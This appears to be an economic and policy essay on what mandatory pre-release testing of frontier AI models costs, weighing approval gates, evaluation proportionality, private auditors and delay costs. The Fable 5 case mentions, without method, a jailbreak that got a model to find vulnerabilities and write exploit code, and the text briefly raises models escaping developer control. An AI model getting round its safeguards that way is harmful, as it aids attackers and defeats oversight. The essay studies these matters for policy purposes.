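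A better comparison is the time that evaluators get with a finished model. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to selected partners. Castro's range is roughly 60 to 110 times as long. The lobbying firm BGR reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, asked for "a few days or a few weeks", according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

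His worry about slow agencies still holds after the correction. The 30-day limit applies to a voluntary scheme. Officials who had to approve models would have reason to ask for more time, because people would blame them for a disaster. Carvao notes that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it has experience testing models, but not deciding whether to approve them. Chilson says that models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. By that estimate, even a 30-day review would take up 7% to 10% of a model's useful life.

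A long review does not guarantee a good one either. The 737 MAX took five years to certify, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, played a part in both accidents.

### Politics, with a veto and without one

The opponents' best argument is about politics. A developer can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, so officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, and a company losing sales every week will be inclined to give in. Castro concludes that technical decisions would become political and companies would compete on their standing with regulators as well as on the quality of their models. He asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

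The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes how one administration might ask for guardrails against cyberweapons before approving a model, and a later one might ask about the opinions a model expresses. China offers a loose precedent, since its 2023 rules require security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Carvao, who supports narrow and fast reviews in the United States, warns that China's system mixes safety with political control.

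Sexton answers that a standing government veto "is already the status quo", as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. He writes that no systematic evaluation had found the Anthropic model more dangerous than its rivals. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone.

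Sexton wants government approval before release, but even Juan Londoño, a determined opponent of it, largely agrees with him here. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño expects formal vetting to lead to political retaliation and let industry capture the regulator. But he calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than a formal one. Under a statute, officials would have to publish their reasons, hear appeals and stay within the powers that Congress gave them, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño asks Congress to put the process into law.

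Informal control has spread since then. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, while binding bills stalled in the Senate. By December, a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

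Castro wrote before the Fable directive, although he foresaw that officials might use government contracts to influence releases. His comparison now needs a different starting point, because an approval gate would replace or add to a veto that the executive branch already uses without published standards.

The effects of an approval requirement would be very different depending on whether it replaced that veto or added to it. If Congress requires approval before release and leaves export controls as they are, an administration will have two ways to stop a model it dislikes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would create such a requirement, in effect formalizes the administration's current approach. Sexton himself admits that giving the executive branch authority over releases would leave room for more interference like that in the Fable case.

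Congress could also write a law that narrows officials' power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains that a leaked draft from Anthropic arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, but Castro might count that in the draft's favor. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, describes a June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would let a state or federal attorney general go to court if a private auditor found a model too dangerous to release. The government would then have to persuade a judge, who is outside the administration. If officials did nothing, the developer could release the model, whereas if release required government approval, it would have to keep waiting.

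### Models from abroad and models kept inside

Castro also argues that an approval requirement would be easy to get around. Other countries will keep building frontier models, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so determined attackers will get the abilities they want. American companies would bear the costs of the rule, and the world would be hardly any safer. He compares this with attempts to restrict encryption, which burden mainstream American providers and leave criminals free to use something else.

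The conclusion follows only if foreign models are as capable as American ones at the same time. If they trail by six months, holding back a dangerous American model keeps its abilities from most attackers for up to six months. That delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. Chilson thinks it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models, which makes sense only if a head start is useful. But if foreign developers have already caught up, Castro is right that requiring approval before release would do little to prevent misuse.

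Besides being misused, an American model could escape its developer's control, and the availability of a Chinese model does nothing to prevent that. A check before release is also most useful for American open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extends METR's warning about dangers before release. In comments that the advocacy group Encode reproduces, she says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use frontier models internally, and that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which the public and independent experts have no access to the most advanced models. Faster approval would shorten that period but would not reduce the risks from internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators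 inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. That would meet her objection, but it would require a far more intrusive regulator than the one Castro already fears.

### Small developers and weak defenses

Chilson argues that approval rules protect the companies that are already ahead from competition, partly because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A large company can hire lawyers and compliance staff, and can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval. A start-up or a university laboratory can do neither. The arithmetic supports him, since a $5 million evaluation is 0.5% of a $1 billion development budget and 10% of a $50 million one.

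Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, said its duties would vary with a developer's size and would focus on a "handful of companies". Even with an exemption, a growing company would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and small firms that build on another company's model would have to wait whenever that company did.

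Castro's last argument is that the fault lies with the insecure code and outdated equipment that hospitals, utilities and other critical services run on. Criminals were exploiting these weaknesses long before frontier models could help them, and he writes that AI merely "changed the economics of exploiting them". He concludes that the government should improve cybersecurity and stop trying to suppress what models can do.

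Castro's premises are true, but a change in the economics of crime is serious. If an attack that took a skilled team a month now takes an amateur an afternoon, there will be more attacks on the same bad code. Whether testing models or improving software is the better policy depends on how much safety each buys per dollar, and Castro doesn't compare them. The two policies also work together. CAISI says its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Better software also wouldn't help much against a biological weapon.

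### Objections that need a gate

The arguments about politics and prior restraint apply only if the government has a veto over release, or something that works like one. They don't apply to mandatory testing without a veto, which OpenAI has proposed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The Cato Institute tries to extend the speech argument to rules that don't require approval before release. Commenting on a bill that would rely on private auditors, it warns that voluntary standards, required disclosures and aggressive audits could together push developers to restrict lawful speech. It suggests keeping the duties neutral about content and limiting them to a list of catastrophic harms. A law that required tests for cyberattacks and pathogens could meet both conditions.

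Other objections also apply to requirements short of approval. Required testing can delay a release even if the government has no veto, though a duty to report hardly would. Any duty would burden small firms somewhat, because even a report takes staff time. Foreign developers who publish their models online could ignore a testing requirement as easily as an approval requirement, though American companies would lose less by complying with a testing requirement. Toner's objection doesn't apply to a duty to test or report on models that a company uses internally.

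### The price of voluntary testing

Castro proposes instead that Congress give CAISI more money and let it work with developers voluntarily. He doesn't say how much money, or what else the new staff might have done. On IFP's figures, the increase would be between $11 million and $69 million a year, which is small enough that the omission doesn't weaken his case much.

A more serious omission is what happens when a developer refuses to take part, or releases a model after a bad result. Castro observes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access. If so, a legal duty to allow testing would impose little burden on them, and would mainly bind a developer that changed its mind.

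Voluntary testing also carries political risks. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, reports continuing fears that the voluntary system will become mandatory, and Londoño expects the government to retaliate against companies that stay out of it. By November he was recommending legislation again, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) he argues for a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns and could survive a presidential veto.

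Chilson also supports voluntary testing without estimating its cost. He insists that any safety evaluation must account for the benefits lost to delay, such as timely diagnoses. That is a fair demand, and it applies equally to the harm from a dangerous model that a developer releases because testing was optional. The largest omitted cost is probably that of Castro's plan to "radically improve cybersecurity". He doesn't estimate how much it would cost to replace insecure software across the country's critical systems, or how many years it would take.

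## The case for requiring only evaluations worth their burden

Between a general mandate and voluntary testing, regulators could require an evaluation only if it is worth the burden it places on a developer. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, is the fullest attempt to work out when an evaluation meets that standard. Nine of its 22 authors work at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though they write in a personal capacity. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for serious risks, so these officials have to decide how much testing they can reasonably demand.

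### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, which means that their demands must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these three conditions to individual evaluations.

An evaluation is suitable if it has enough informational value, which the authors suggest judging by four criteria. A realistic evaluation resembles actual use or attack, so a hacking test should include messy inputs and missing information. A sensitive one registers changes in ability, which is impossible if every model passes or every model fails. A specific one measures something that matters to the risk, such as a step an attacker would have to complete. A rigorous one follows the science of measurement, so that it measures what its designers intend and gives similar results when repeated. All four are matters of degree, and the authors would have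 regulators decide case by case, with scientific advice, how much of each is enough.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation yields at least as much information with less burden. The burden consists of intrusiveness and resources. An evaluation is intrusive if it interferes with the developer's business, its systems or its users' experience, as when testers need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt a service. The resources include the effort of building the evaluation and fitting it to the developer's systems, and the computing, time and people needed to run it.

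Evaluations can be plotted on a chart with burden along the bottom and informational value up the side. Each testing method forms a curve, where each point is a possible evaluation, because testers can run the same method with ten tasks or a thousand, or give the model better tools. A regulator can't justify requiring an $80,000 evaluation if a $50,000 one is equally informative. A $200,000 evaluation remains an option if its users learn more from it than from anything cheaper. The remaining options form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which more information always means more burden.

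Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier based on how dangerous the model seems, how widely the developer will release it and how much the developer can afford. Whether affordability should count is debatable, since a small company's model can injure as many strangers as a large company's. The legal standard is also quite forgiving. A measure fails only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and EU courts leave regulators some discretion in complex technical judgments. A court would therefore probably strike down an extremely expensive test of a harmless model but uphold a test that was slightly worse than doing nothing, although both would fail Demsetz's comparison.

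### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper works through one example, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three methods, all of which let a model make repeated attempts in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest, since it is self-contained and costs little to set up or run. Its designers planted flaws in some code, and testers show the model the segments that contain them. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when shown roughly where it is probably can't do so without the hint.

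BountyBench is closer to the conditions security professionals work in and covers more stages of an attack. Evaluators can see where a model gets stuck, and models are less likely to all score near zero or near the maximum. But evaluators have to set up several systems that work together, and they need more computing power.

CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and tests the whole process from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Having more examples of the same task also makes the results statistically more reliable. It appears to be the most expensive of the three, though the paper gives no prices for any of them. It still leaves out some kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption.

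In the paper's own example, all three methods pass the necessity test, because each can supply a level of information that the other two can't match with as little burden. The test rules out some ways of running each method, but none of the methods themselves. This may be typical, because informational value has several dimensions and an evaluation that is best on any one of them is hard to dismiss as unnecessary. Most decisions about which evaluations to require would then depend on balancing, which is the least developed part of the framework.

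### Starting with the cheap test

The authors suggest testing in tiers. Evaluators begin with a cheap, unobtrusive test, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, they can stop. If the result is inconclusive or worrying, or the model answers everything correctly, they move to more realistic tasks with longer running times and better tools, and continue until they are confident in their estimate of the risk. In the hacking example, a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if the first result was worrying.

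In the earlier invented example, the full test cost $1 million per model, and one model in a hundred was dangerous. Suppose a $10,000 screening test clears 70% of the harmless models, and only the models it doesn't clear need the full test. Testing then costs about $683,000 less per model on average. But any dangerous model the screen clears will skip the full test. Catching dangerous models with the full test was worth an average of $7.84 million per model tested. Ignoring any false alarms it prevents, the screen is therefore worth using only if it wrongly clears fewer than about 9% of the dangerous models the full test would have caught.

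A screen may not be very reliable, because a dangerous model can look harmless when testers put in too little effort. This mistake is worse at the first tier than at later ones, because a model that passes there isn't tested further. HonestCyberEval partly guards against it by making the task easier than a real attack.

The saving also depends on models failing the cheap screening test, and the strongest models now do too well on routine hacking tests to be screened out. Their developers would pay for both the screening test and the full test. Tiering would save more on less capable models, or on dangers where the best models still fail simple tasks.

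EU regulators must also follow the precautionary principle, which adds to the pressure for expensive testing. Mougan and colleagues say the principle gives considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident. They don't say what should happen if evaluators never reach that confidence, which is quite possible for a danger like deception, where the tests are immature.

They acknowledge a larger gap. Nobody has an agreed measure of informational value, a reliable way to tell when two evaluations are equally informative, or a method for weighing information against burden. They call the weighing an open challenge and accept that it will always require some value judgments. For now, a regulator could use the framework to defend a wide range of decisions. They also ask researchers who design evaluations to document what each one costs and how informative it is compared with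 the alternatives. This would take little effort and might have prevented much of the confusion over Wilson's $235,000.

### Costs to people other than the developer

The burden counted in this framework is almost entirely the developer's. Users count only when a test interferes with their experience, for instance by interrupting a model they already use, so people waiting for an unreleased model are left out. Staff time counts as a resource, but the framework doesn't consider what the staff would otherwise have done. A test that occupies four of a company's best safety researchers for two months could have the same burden as one that costs the same amount in contractors and computing, although the first might displace important research.

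The framework also omits the cost of false alarms. A test that often fails harmless models has less informational value, but the burden includes only the cost of the test (roughly *C* in the earlier formula), not the cost of holding those models back (*D*). This omission is partly excusable because the framework concerns a duty to evaluate, not an approval gate. But a developer can still run an evaluation late and postpone its release to wait for the result.

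Including these costs could change which evaluations count as necessary. Suppose two tests are equally informative, but one takes a week and costs the developer $500,000, while the other takes six weeks and costs $300,000. Both figures include all of the developer's own losses. The framework would rule out the faster test as needlessly burdensome. But the faster test would be better for society if the five extra weeks of waiting cost users more than $200,000.

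Proportionality allows a regulator to count such losses. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) include the loss to consumers when a product never reaches the market among the opportunity costs of regulation. They cite an estimate that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and reduced consumers' gains from apps by about a third. Phone apps are a poor guide to frontier models, but the estimate shows that economists can measure costs to users after a rule takes effect.

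### Private verifiers

Regulators could also reduce the burden by having government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, check AI developers' safety claims. The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets*, in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that licensed private regulators compete for the business of the companies they oversee.

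Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a fairly light-touch scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue them for injuries caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition among the private bodies would discourage them from adding too many costly requirements. The commission could grant and revoke licenses but would have no broad power to make rules.

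Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, prefers this to a single government regulator for two main reasons. He thinks agencies are too slow to adopt new technology and too dependent on Congress for money. He also fears that every profession AI threatens, including law, medicine and teaching, would lobby a central regulator and use it to make AI less useful. By June 2026 he was also open to compulsory certification. In *What Should Be Done*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued for auditing companies instead of individual models, partly because developers produce many models and may soon update them continuously. An annual audit of a company need not delay any particular release. He disclosed in the same post that he was about to join OpenAI.

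Ball would start by having auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans. He acknowledges that a company could pass by writing an undemanding plan, but he answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent one, that the leading companies are currently best placed to try, and that auditors would learn enough from the inside to improve the standards. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organizations, but Fathom describes the job differently. In a Washington Examiner op-ed, it compares verification to a crash test of the product and says that verification is not an audit of whether a company kept its word. Testing the product would require the evaluations priced earlier, while auditing a company against its plan might consist largely of interviews and records. Lawmakers therefore need to know which kind of verification is meant before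 they can estimate its cost.

The main objection, raised in LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, which gives a verifier a financial reason to be lenient. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which depend on fees from the companies whose debt they rate. He adds that verification is less of an alternative to government than it looks, since verifiers need licenses, access to private systems and the power to withdraw a certificate, all of which rest on state enforcement.

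Ball anticipated that verifiers might be too lenient. If a verifier ignored a client's failings, the commission could revoke the verifier's license, and all of its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. Developers would then have a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for laxity. But the penalty, which Ball himself calls a blunt instrument, would also hit clients that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to use it.

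The small number of developers makes the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If three verifiers shared them, each would have one or two such clients, and a verifier that refused a certificate could lose half or all of its frontier business. So small a market would also leave little room for the competition that is supposed to keep costs down. The institute suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That depends on whether a government can hire the staff, which Ball doubts.

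In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), including Ball, would add safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors. These would probably make audits more honest, but they cost money, and each adds to the system's burden. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, much like the tiers in the *Science* paper. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the top two aren't feasible yet.

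LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. Insurance would also avoid an easily missed cost of Ball's scheme, which attracts developers partly at the expense of victims. If a certified developer's model helps a criminal injure somebody, the victim can't recover anything from the developer. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people poorly, with only about half of the money reaching them, but under his scheme these victims would get nothing from the developer. A pilot in Connecticut may provide some evidence. A law from the spring of 2026 lets the state approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates will help developers in court without protecting them completely.

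### Automating compliance

AI itself might reduce the burden. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects automation to bring the cost of complying with most regulation close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation, expect AI systems to run evaluations, search other models for weaknesses, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. But they expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does, because some work, such as guarding a data center, still takes people.

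One proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature would pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI could bring the cost of complying with it below a set level. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and ease the burden on small companies.

A rule that takes effect only once AI systems can competently evaluate frontier models might come into force after the dangers arrive. A system that can do this is likely to be very capable itself, and somebody will have released its predecessors before the rule applied. The rule would also give developers that dislike it a reason not to build the evaluation tools that would bring it into force.

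Automation would reduce some testing costs more than others. Computers already do most of the work in an agent evaluation such as PaperBench. Automation could save more on writing new tasks and attacking safeguards, which take up experts' time. It would save little on an uplift study, which needs human participants. O'Keefe and Frazier warn in Lawfare that opportunity costs may remain even when the paperwork is free.

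Marino and Lane describe an automated system in more detail. One program, the Inspector, would continually check an AI system against the law. When it found a violation, it would send a diagnosis to a second program, the Mechanic, which might filter the training data, retrain the model or correct the documentation. The two would repeat this process until the AI system passed. A regulator or auditor could run the Inspector while the developer ran the Mechanic, which would allow an outside check without exposing all of the developer's secrets.

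The main objection, which Marino and Lane discuss themselves, is that a program may not be able to measure compliance. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure bias or how well people can understand a model's decisions, and some legal duties call for judgment more than a yes or no. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for evaluations in general, but it could do more damage here because the Mechanic would keep changing a model until it passed the Inspector's check. If that check measured the wrong thing, the developer would end up with a model that passed but was no safer.

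## What it costs to delay a useful model

Automated testing could make an evaluation almost free for the developer, but users would still lose out if a useful model's release had to wait for the results. The cost of this delay is the number of days lost multiplied by the value the new model adds each day over the best one already available, and both numbers are easy to exaggerate.

### Counting the days and the value

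An evaluation delays a release only by the days it runs past the planned release date. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on April 15, because engineers need the time to add safeguards and prepare servers. If outside evaluators start a 30-day test on March 5, they finish on April 4 and delay nothing. But the engineers will keep changing the model during the test, and the law may require evaluators to test the version that customers will use. If that version is ready only on April 10, the same test delays the release by 25 days, to May 10. Testing an earlier version causes less delay but is less informative, especially about safeguards that the engineers haven't finished.

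Delaying a model usually loses much less than the total value of using it, because people can keep using the old one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 series, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A customer who spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 would lose about $5,000 for each day that Terra was late. Society might lose even less, because if Terra cost OpenAI as much to run as GPT-5.5, the lower price would mostly move money from the company to its customers. Society's loss would be any saving in running costs, plus the value of the extra work customers would have done at the lower price.

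The loss is much larger for some users, such as a research team with a problem that only the new model can solve, which loses the full value of having the answer sooner. A month's delay can also do more harm to a patient who needs a diagnosis than to a company redesigning its website. An estimate of a new model's daily value should also include the harm it can prevent, for example by finding security flaws that defenders then repair.

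An estimate of the cost of delay should use the model's daily value in full use, even though customers take weeks to adopt a new model. A late launch also delays adoption, so if the model's successor still arrives on its original date, the lost days come from the end of the model's life, when the most people are using it.

Users lose more from each day of delay when a rule applies to every developer than when only one company is delayed. If only one model is late, a rival may release something just as good in the meantime, and users can switch to it. A rule that delays every developer removes that option. The delays don't necessarily add up from one generation to the next. If developers keep working on the next model during a 30-day wait, each model arrives only 30 days late. But if the wait holds up the research itself, the fourth model in a row could be 120 days late.

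### How likely the harm has to be

A test that delays a model is worth running if

*p* × *H* > *C* + *vT*

Here *H* is the size of a harm, *C* is the cost of testing, *v* is the daily value the model adds and *T* is the number of days lost. The letter *p* is now the chance that testing averts the harm, whereas earlier it was the chance that the model is dangerous.

In an invented example, a new model adds $20 million a day, as it would if ten million people each gained $2. The test costs $5 million and might avert a harm of $100 billion. If it delays the model by 30 days, the delay costs $600 million and the total is $605 million, so *p* must exceed about 0.6%, or one chance in 165. If it delays the model by only five days, the total is $105 million and *p* must exceed about 0.1%. The answer also depends on how large the harm could be:

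| Days lost | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

In the bottom row, the delay matters far more than the price of the test. Making the test free would lower the break-even chance for a $100 billion harm only from 0.605% to 0.6%, while cutting the delay from 30 days to five would lower it nearly sixfold. So if an evaluation also holds up the release, whether it costs $235,000 or $5 million makes little difference.

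Five million dollars is a reasonable price for a thorough evaluation, though some developers may spend more. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost a little over $1 million, not including pay for the human experts who also attacked the safeguards.

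*p* is easy to overestimate. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, the test catches half of them, and 40% of those catches make no difference because the developer would have found the problem anyway or an attacker could have used another model. Then *p* is 2% × 50% × 60%, or 0.6%, which is just short of break-even for the 30-day delay and well above it for the five-day one. Using the full 2% as *p* would make the 30-day delay look well worthwhile.

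A test can also block a safe model by mistake. If *q* is the chance of that and *B* is its cost, the condition becomes

*p* × *H* > *C* + *vT* + *q* × *B*

Suppose the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, and each mistake keeps a model off the market for another 90 days. At $20 million a day, each mistake costs $1.8 billion, which averages about $180 million per model tested. This raises the break-even chance from about 0.6% to 0.8% for the 30-day test, and from about 0.1% to nearly 0.3% for the five-day test. With the five-day test, the mistakes cost more than the test and the ordinary wait combined. If a regulator rushes evaluators and makes them less accurate, the added mistakes could cancel much of the savings from the shorter wait.

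Nobody can estimate *p* well enough to tell 0.6% from 0.1%, but the condition is still useful because it shows how worried someone would have to be to favor a particular test. Someone who puts the chance of averting a $100 billion harm at one in ten thousand should reject even the five-day test in this example, while someone who puts it at one in fifty should accept both tests. Anyone in between has good reason to argue about the number of days, which legislators can control.

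### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, the US government held up two frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it on June 12, when the government's export controls took effect. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a jailbreak by Amazon researchers led to the controls. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

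When Anthropic tested weaker models, several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the shutdown averted very little harm from that technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check. The government's stated worry was that hostile actors might bypass the models' guardrails more generally, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

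The 19 days are a poor guide to the cost of a routine evaluation. The government acted after release, on a report from another company, and the shutdown lasted until officials were satisfied with Anthropic's response. Losing a model without notice is also more disruptive than waiting for one. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are back* describes companies in finance and healthcare losing tools built into their daily work. That probably exaggerates the damage from losing Fable 5 itself, since few companies could have come to depend on it in the three days it had been available.

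Some of the cost continued after the model came back, so an estimate that ends on July 1 would leave it out. Anthropic had already moved staff to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In the invented example, a filter that reduced the model's daily value by 1% for 300 days would cost $60 million, as much as three more days of delay.

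On June 24, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve access "customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, and the concern was cybersecurity. OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26 and released the model to everyone on July 9. *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) had reported the July 9 date the day before.

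*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the review went through CAISI and that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks. If those changes made the model safer, they count as a benefit of the review. OpenAI still objected to the process, arguing in its announcement that such restrictions keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

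Most customers waited 13 days, which would cost $260 million at the invented figure of $20 million a day. The true cost was probably lower, because the trusted partners had the model throughout. OpenAI also kept testing its safeguards during the preview and attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty about what the model could do, so it might have held a shorter preview even without a request from the government.

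OpenAI also had no standing review process to plan around. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had announced it would evaluate new models but had not settled how. Under a settled process, a developer could schedule the review alongside its own preparations and perhaps lose no days. But an agency with a queue of models could also take much longer than 13 days.

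### Anthropic's six weeks

News reports differ on a third delay, which Anthropic imposed on itself. On November 30, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying the release of its latest model by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) instead described a delay in training.

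They were all reporting on the same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes two separate delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the paragraph in which Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson quotes that passage and seems to have combined the two delays.

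Amodei says Anthropic postponed the pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He says no security incident caused the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's current models remained available, so users lost nothing in November or December. They will lose something only if the postponement delays the next model's release.

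A six-week pause may not delay the model's release by six weeks. Anthropic could shorten a later stage, or use the idle computers to improve another model. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where StanislavKrym posted the paragraph, wondered whether the pause was partly the normal gap between training runs. But a delay this early can push back every later stage, which a test on a finished model doesn't necessarily do.

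Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the delay damaging for Anthropic, but it also limits the loss to users, who can turn to a rival's model. The delay was voluntary and involved no outside testing, so it doesn't measure the cost of an evaluation.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of what these delays cost users, and there seems to be no independent estimate. An economist with access to billing records could probably make one by comparing how much customers used Fable 5 and its older alternative, Opus 4.8, at their different prices before and after the shutdown. Until somebody does this, any value for *v*, including the $20 million here, is a guess.

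### What drug approval shows

Medicine has a much longer record of delaying useful products to test them. In 1962, Congress required American drug companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. He weighed the benefits patients lost from missing drugs against the money they saved by not buying useless ones, and concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

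New drugs also became rarer in Britain, where the law did not yet require proof that they worked, so the American law probably explains only part of the decline. Peltzman's estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of AI evaluations. The American law added a requirement to show that a drug worked, and much of the loss came from drugs that never reached the market. The main proposals for frontier models would test for danger and leave customers to judge whether a model is useful.

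A later study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, 2005), addresses delay more directly. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. The study estimated that faster access to drugs was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the gain.

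This suggests that a government can reduce delay by paying for more staff while keeping the test. In the invented example, cutting a review from 30 days to five would save $500 million for each model, while IFP's larger budget for CAISI was $84 million for a year. Hiring would produce that saving only if the review was slow because it lacked staff. Some of the time goes to the testing itself, and an agent may need days to work through a long task no matter how many officials work on the review.

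The comparison with drugs is weaker for safety. Philipson and his colleagues could put an upper bound on the harm by looking at drugs withdrawn from the market. Nobody has a similar record of dangerous frontier models, and the worst harms people fear haven't happened. A bad drug mostly injures those who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a model that helped somebody start an epidemic would injure people who had never used it.

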